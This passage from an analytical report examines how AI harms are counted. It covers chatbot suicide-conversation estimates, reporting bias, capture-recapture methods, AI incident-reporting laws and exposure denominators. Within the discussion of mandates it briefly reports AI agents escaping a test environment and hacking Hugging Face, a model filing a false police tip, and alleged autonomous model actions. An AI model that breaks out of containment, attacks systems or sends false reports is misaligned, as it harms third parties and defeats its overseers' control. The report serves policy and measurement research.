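|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | triples |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | rises by two-thirds |
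| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | falls by 44% |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | nearly ten times as many |
| Harms in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 4 | four times as many |

On these figures, conversations became safer on average, but the total number of harmful ones grew. Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in this result. When they include rough margins of error for each input, their model assigns this result a weight of 59%, the possibility that use and harm per conversation both rose 10%, and no verdict 32%.

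The yearly totals also don't show the fall in late 2025. With the same inputs, bad conversations would have reached about 600,000 a month in July 2025 and dropped to about 130,000 by December, close to the level of January 2024. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but monthly harm was falling fast by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

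### Testing the assumptions

Because the researchers used 0.15% for both years, the figure has no effect on the share of conversations that went wrong, but it does affect the totals. One survey found that twice as many US adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024. If people also became more likely to talk to chatbots about suicide, 0.15% is too high for 2024, and the true number of such conversations more than tripled.

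The failure rates matter more, and they all come from OpenAI. ChatGPT's share of use was falling over this period, so the estimate increasingly covered chatbots that OpenAI had never tested. Some of these are companion apps, which play characters, are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 42% instead of 33%, and there would be about 5 million bad conversations. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by less than a third.

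OpenAI also measured these rates on deliberately difficult conversations. A model that fails 60% of hard cases may fail a much smaller share of ordinary ones, so 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. If the models failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 and the trend would be the same. But an update could improve a model's results on hard cases much more than on ordinary ones, and then the improvement per conversation would be smaller than 44%. OpenAI published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the rate for early 2024 is an extrapolation.

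A multiplication factor has to compare counts of the same thing. The CDC's factor for *Salmonella* compares infections with infections, but dividing 4 million bad conversations by the four harms in AIM would compare chatbot responses with people who died or were injured. The resulting ratio of a million to one therefore doesn't show what share of harms AIM misses. Most bad responses presumably don't lead to a suicide, and nobody has measured how many do. Finding out how many such deaths AIM misses would require an independent estimate of how many occur.

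### Does a stable bias cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues accept that the available sources miss most harm, but they argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out between two periods. The arithmetic is correct:

**recorded trend = true trend × (reporting probability in year 2 ÷ reporting probability in year 1)**

If the probability of reporting a harm stays the same from one year to the next, the recorded trend matches the true one, even if the record contains only one harm in a thousand. For example, the FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only 4.8% of consumer-fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Correcting for this would multiply both numbers by about 20, so the increase would still be about 50%. But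 the surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, so they can't show whether the share of victims who complain changed between 2024 and 2025.

Their own chatbot example suggests that reporting can change quickly. Matching AIM entries rose nearly tenfold while the estimated number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds, so entries per bad conversation rose almost sixfold. Entries and conversations measure different things, and the estimate is rough, but the errors considered above are too small to explain the gap. AIM's raw trend greatly overstated how fast the problem was growing.

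Companies also change what they disclose. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) report that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. If employees then report more problems and OpenAI publishes some of them, the databases could gain entries even if the number of problems has not increased.

The shift needn't be large to mislead. A rise of two-thirds in the record could come entirely from an equal rise in the reporting probability, a smaller shift than the CDC's figures imply for the *E. coli* strains. Mengesha and colleagues say that their argument assumes a fixed method of measurement, but AIM has changed its classifier and apparently its categories since 2024, so its raw counts don't meet that condition.

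### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many cases are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists have adapted it for disease. Suppose one list of harms has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 cases are on both. The first list therefore contains half of the cases on the second. If the lists are independent, the first should also contain about half of all cases, so the total is about 200:

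**total = (100 × 80) ÷ 40 = 200**

The two lists together contain 140 different cases, which leaves an estimated 60 that neither one found.

The calculation fails if cases on one list are more likely than the rest to be on the other. AIM and the AIID both depend on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially. Suppose there are 1,000 harms and newspapers report 200 of them. One database picks up half of the reported harms and the other independently picks up 40%. They would list 100 and 80 cases, with 40 in common, as in the example, and the formula would again give 200, which is the number of harms in the news. The other 800 had no chance of appearing on either list, so the overlap contains no information about them.

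Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the two databases describe shared cases so differently that a researcher recognizes only 20 of the 40, the estimate doubles to 400. AIM's software sometimes fails to match two of its own entries about the same event, so a researcher would need to check matches with another database carefully by hand. Estimating the harms that never make the news would also require at least one list from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records or complaints to a regulator.

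## What mandatory reporting would and would not fix

Companies that run AI systems know of some harms that no journalist has heard about. A law requiring them to report those harms would create a record that doesn't depend on news coverage. The European Union and a few US states have passed such laws, but these cover only some companies and events, and the public sees little of what companies report.

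### Who must report

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay | Nothing required |
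| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | A yearly anonymized summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The state | 72 hours | Nothing required |

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of Article 73. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of rights breaches. Mengesha and colleagues note that Article 55 covers the providers of general-purpose models with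 systemic risk but not the companies that deploy them.

The start date of Article 73 is less clear. The EU AI Act website's *Article 73* page gives August 2, 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that July's amendments did not change the Act's general start date. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amendments postponed the obligations on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it may produce few reports before those dates.

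California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the state has not yet had to publish a count. The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so the total could depend partly on how many of the public's reports its staff review.

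New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors examine internal incident logs, they could count the reportable events a company left out of its reports.

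### Federal proposals

US federal incident reporting is mostly voluntary so far. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a way to do so. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices, including channels for reporting near misses.

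Two bills from June 2026 differ on whether reporting should be mandatory. The House Science Committee's summary of *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary program and a national database of AI vulnerabilities and failures, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set up. H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates to report certain events within seven days, such as a model trying to evade human oversight or someone stealing its weights (the numbers that make it work). They would also have to report dangerous capabilities and near misses, where only luck prevented an incident. Fines could reach $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense.

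### How far down the pyramid a duty reaches

A duty to report applies to events a company already knows about, so it can reduce underreporting but does little about under-ascertainment. In the following invented example, a new law raises the share of reportable events that companies pass on from 10% to 90%.

| Level | Share of the level above | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
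| Involve a company the law covers | 60% | 600 | 600 |
| Company detects the harm | 40% | 240 | 240 |
| Harm meets the legal threshold | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| Company reports it | 10%, then 90% | 6 | 54 |

If companies obey the reporting law almost perfectly, the official count rises ninefold, but the record still contains only 5.4% of the harms. Of the 946 missing harms, 400 involve companies the law doesn't cover, 360 went undetected, 180 were too minor to require a report, and only six are missing because a company broke the law.

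A case from Philadelphia shows how much reporting depends on detection. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. By Hoefer's account, the company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026) and The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026).

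Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so even if the tip had been reportable, a report in early October would have been on time. The police couldn't have reported it as an AI incident either. They received the tip in July, but it had been marked as spam, and nothing indicated that an AI had sent it.

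The legal threshold can exclude even a major, widely known event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law as passed counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

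Other harms come from people with no duty to report. A criminal who clones a voice to defraud someone won't file a report, and the software's developer may never learn of the fraud. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed AI-specific reporting duties, which left most of the world's AI systems outside any such rules.

Finding undetected harms requires a duty to look for them, such as the one in Article 72 of the AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform for as long as they are in use. A supplier of credit models that did this well might notice that a model was penalizing applicants from certain postcodes, a pattern no single applicant could see. But Article 72 doesn't say how to analyze the data, and the European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance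 on monitoring plans.

### What existing mandates have recorded

The federal government has required carmakers to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance since 2021. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its first summary in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance, or about 70%. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A company that monitors its products closely has more to report, so its products can look more dangerous than those of a company that doesn't.

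A company can also file a report that leaves out the most important fact. After the October 2023 accident in San Francisco, Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Securities law provides a broader test, because companies listed in the United States must warn investors about risks that could matter to them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, including the AIID and AIM, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in those incidents. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk that led to the incident.

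| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Unlike a security breach, which costs the company money, a weaker press harms everyone else. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

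The test was lenient, since a general warning that a company's AI might make mistakes could count as disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues found that almost half of the valid matches rested on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even when they accepted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of incidents had no match. The low share that companies reported shows how little a mandate captures about harm to the public when its threshold is harm to investors. It doesn't measure disobedience, because securities law doesn't require a report of each incident. The sample also comes from public databases, so the results can't show how companies treat harms that never became public.

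### Why companies avoid writing harms down

Sean McGregor, the founder of the AIID, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the law discourages companies from keeping the records that mandatory reporting would draw on. He points out that anyone suing for damages must establish a harm, and an incident report is a written account of one that the plaintiff may be able to obtain. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have the most reason not to document it. His main example is a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

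Events since then fit his argument. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier. Four days after that suit, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, even though the state's reporting law had not covered it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

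McGregor describes an incentive but does not measure how many records companies have failed to keep. Staying silent is also legally risky, since a company that hides a known danger may face a worse case later. He also says that many companies already collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. A mandate could draw on those records if its definitions were broad enough.

One answer is to keep incident reports out of court. H.R. 9477 would bar plaintiffs and prosecutors from using a report against the company that filed it, and would bar governments from using its contents to regulate that company. Victims could still sue on evidence they obtained independently. SB 53's reporting section keeps reports from the public but does not bar their use in court. Legal protection should make reports more candid. But H.R. 9477 would also exempt them from public disclosure, and it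 has no equivalent of California's yearly summary, so researchers would get no count unless the government chose to release one.

McGregor favors blameless reporting like aviation's, where people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repeat rather than punish them. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability. That could make products safer, but it would give outsiders no more data than they have now.

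He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because companies and agencies have shared data on software vulnerabilities for decades. This is politically easier, but the resulting record would omit many of the harms in the AIID. It might also omit the Philadelphia tip, since it involved no break-in. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes similarly distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI is the source of the trouble.

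### Combining several kinds of report

A company can't report a harm that only the victim has noticed. In a March 2024 report, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) therefore proposed a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The plan, summarized in CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, would require companies to report certain incidents, let individuals and organizations report others under clear guidelines, and give the public, journalists and watchdog groups a simple way to report what they have seen. An independent agency would investigate significant cases.

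The explainer draws partly on health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Citizen reports have their own bias, because people can report an AI incident only if they realize that an AI was involved and know where to complain. But these reports can reveal harms that companies never detect or prefer not to record.

Collecting both company reports and citizen complaints would also give a regulator two lists for capture–recapture that don't come from the news. The lists would not be fully independent, because a company may learn of a harm from a complaint made to it, but they would probably be less dependent on each other than AIM and the AIID are.

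### Why the count will jump

When a mandate begins, companies start reporting events they used to keep to themselves. In the invented example above, this alone raises the count from 6 to 54. If the companies then improve their monitoring and detect 80% of harms instead of 40%, the count doubles to 108, even though the number of harms has stayed at 1,000 throughout.

Searching for incidents can uncover many of them. The advocacy groups' complaint alleges that after the Hugging Face attack, AI companies were reported to be investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of events in which their models had acted on their own. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and some of the events may turn out to be harmless. But if the complaint's account is right, much of the increase came from companies examining what their models had already done.

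Attention can also change what companies write without changing the risk. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. They also cite a warning that after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

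Overlapping laws could inflate the total further. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident in California, New York and Illinois, so adding the three states' totals could count it three times. Anonymized summaries would make these duplicates hard to find. Regulators could reduce these problems by giving each incident a shared reference number and publishing the dates when it happened and when the company discovered it. Readers could then easily tell whether a rise in reports came from old incidents or new ones.

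### Choosing what to divide by

Even complete reports would not show whether AI was becoming safer per use. California's form for critical safety incidents covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not how much people used the model. H.R. 9477 also leaves usage off its list of contents for each report, although the Secretary of Commerce could add it.

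For medical AI, the choice of exposure measure is itself difficult. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers three:

- Each output of the model, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds, most of them in the background.
- Each decision in which the AI makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these if their electronic records marked them, but most records don't.
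- Each patient encounter in which an AI system is active. This is the easiest to estimate, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one.

The choice can reverse the trend. Suppose a hospital treats the same number of patients two years in a row, but in the second year its software updates each patient's risk score four times as often and clinicians consult it more.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in rate |
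|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 20 | 24 | |
| Per 10,000 patient encounters | 20 (10,000 encounters) | 24 (10,000 encounters) | rises 20% |
| Per 10,000 assisted decisions | 6.7 (30,000 decisions) | 6.0 (40,000 decisions) | falls 10% |
| Per million outputs | 20 (1 million outputs) | 6 (4 million outputs) | falls 70% |

A patient's risk has risen by a fifth, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise a 70% improvement per output, mostly because its software recalculates the same scores more often. A patient who wants to know the risk of a hospital visit needs the rate per encounter. The rate per assisted decision is closer to what a hospital needs to judge how well clinicians and software work together.

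Santoro also wants hospitals to break down any rate by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide a group that fares much worse. He cautions that a rate of bad outcomes per assisted decision can't show that the AI caused them, because some patients would have done badly anyway. Establishing the cause would require a controlled comparison with patients whose clinicians worked without the AI.
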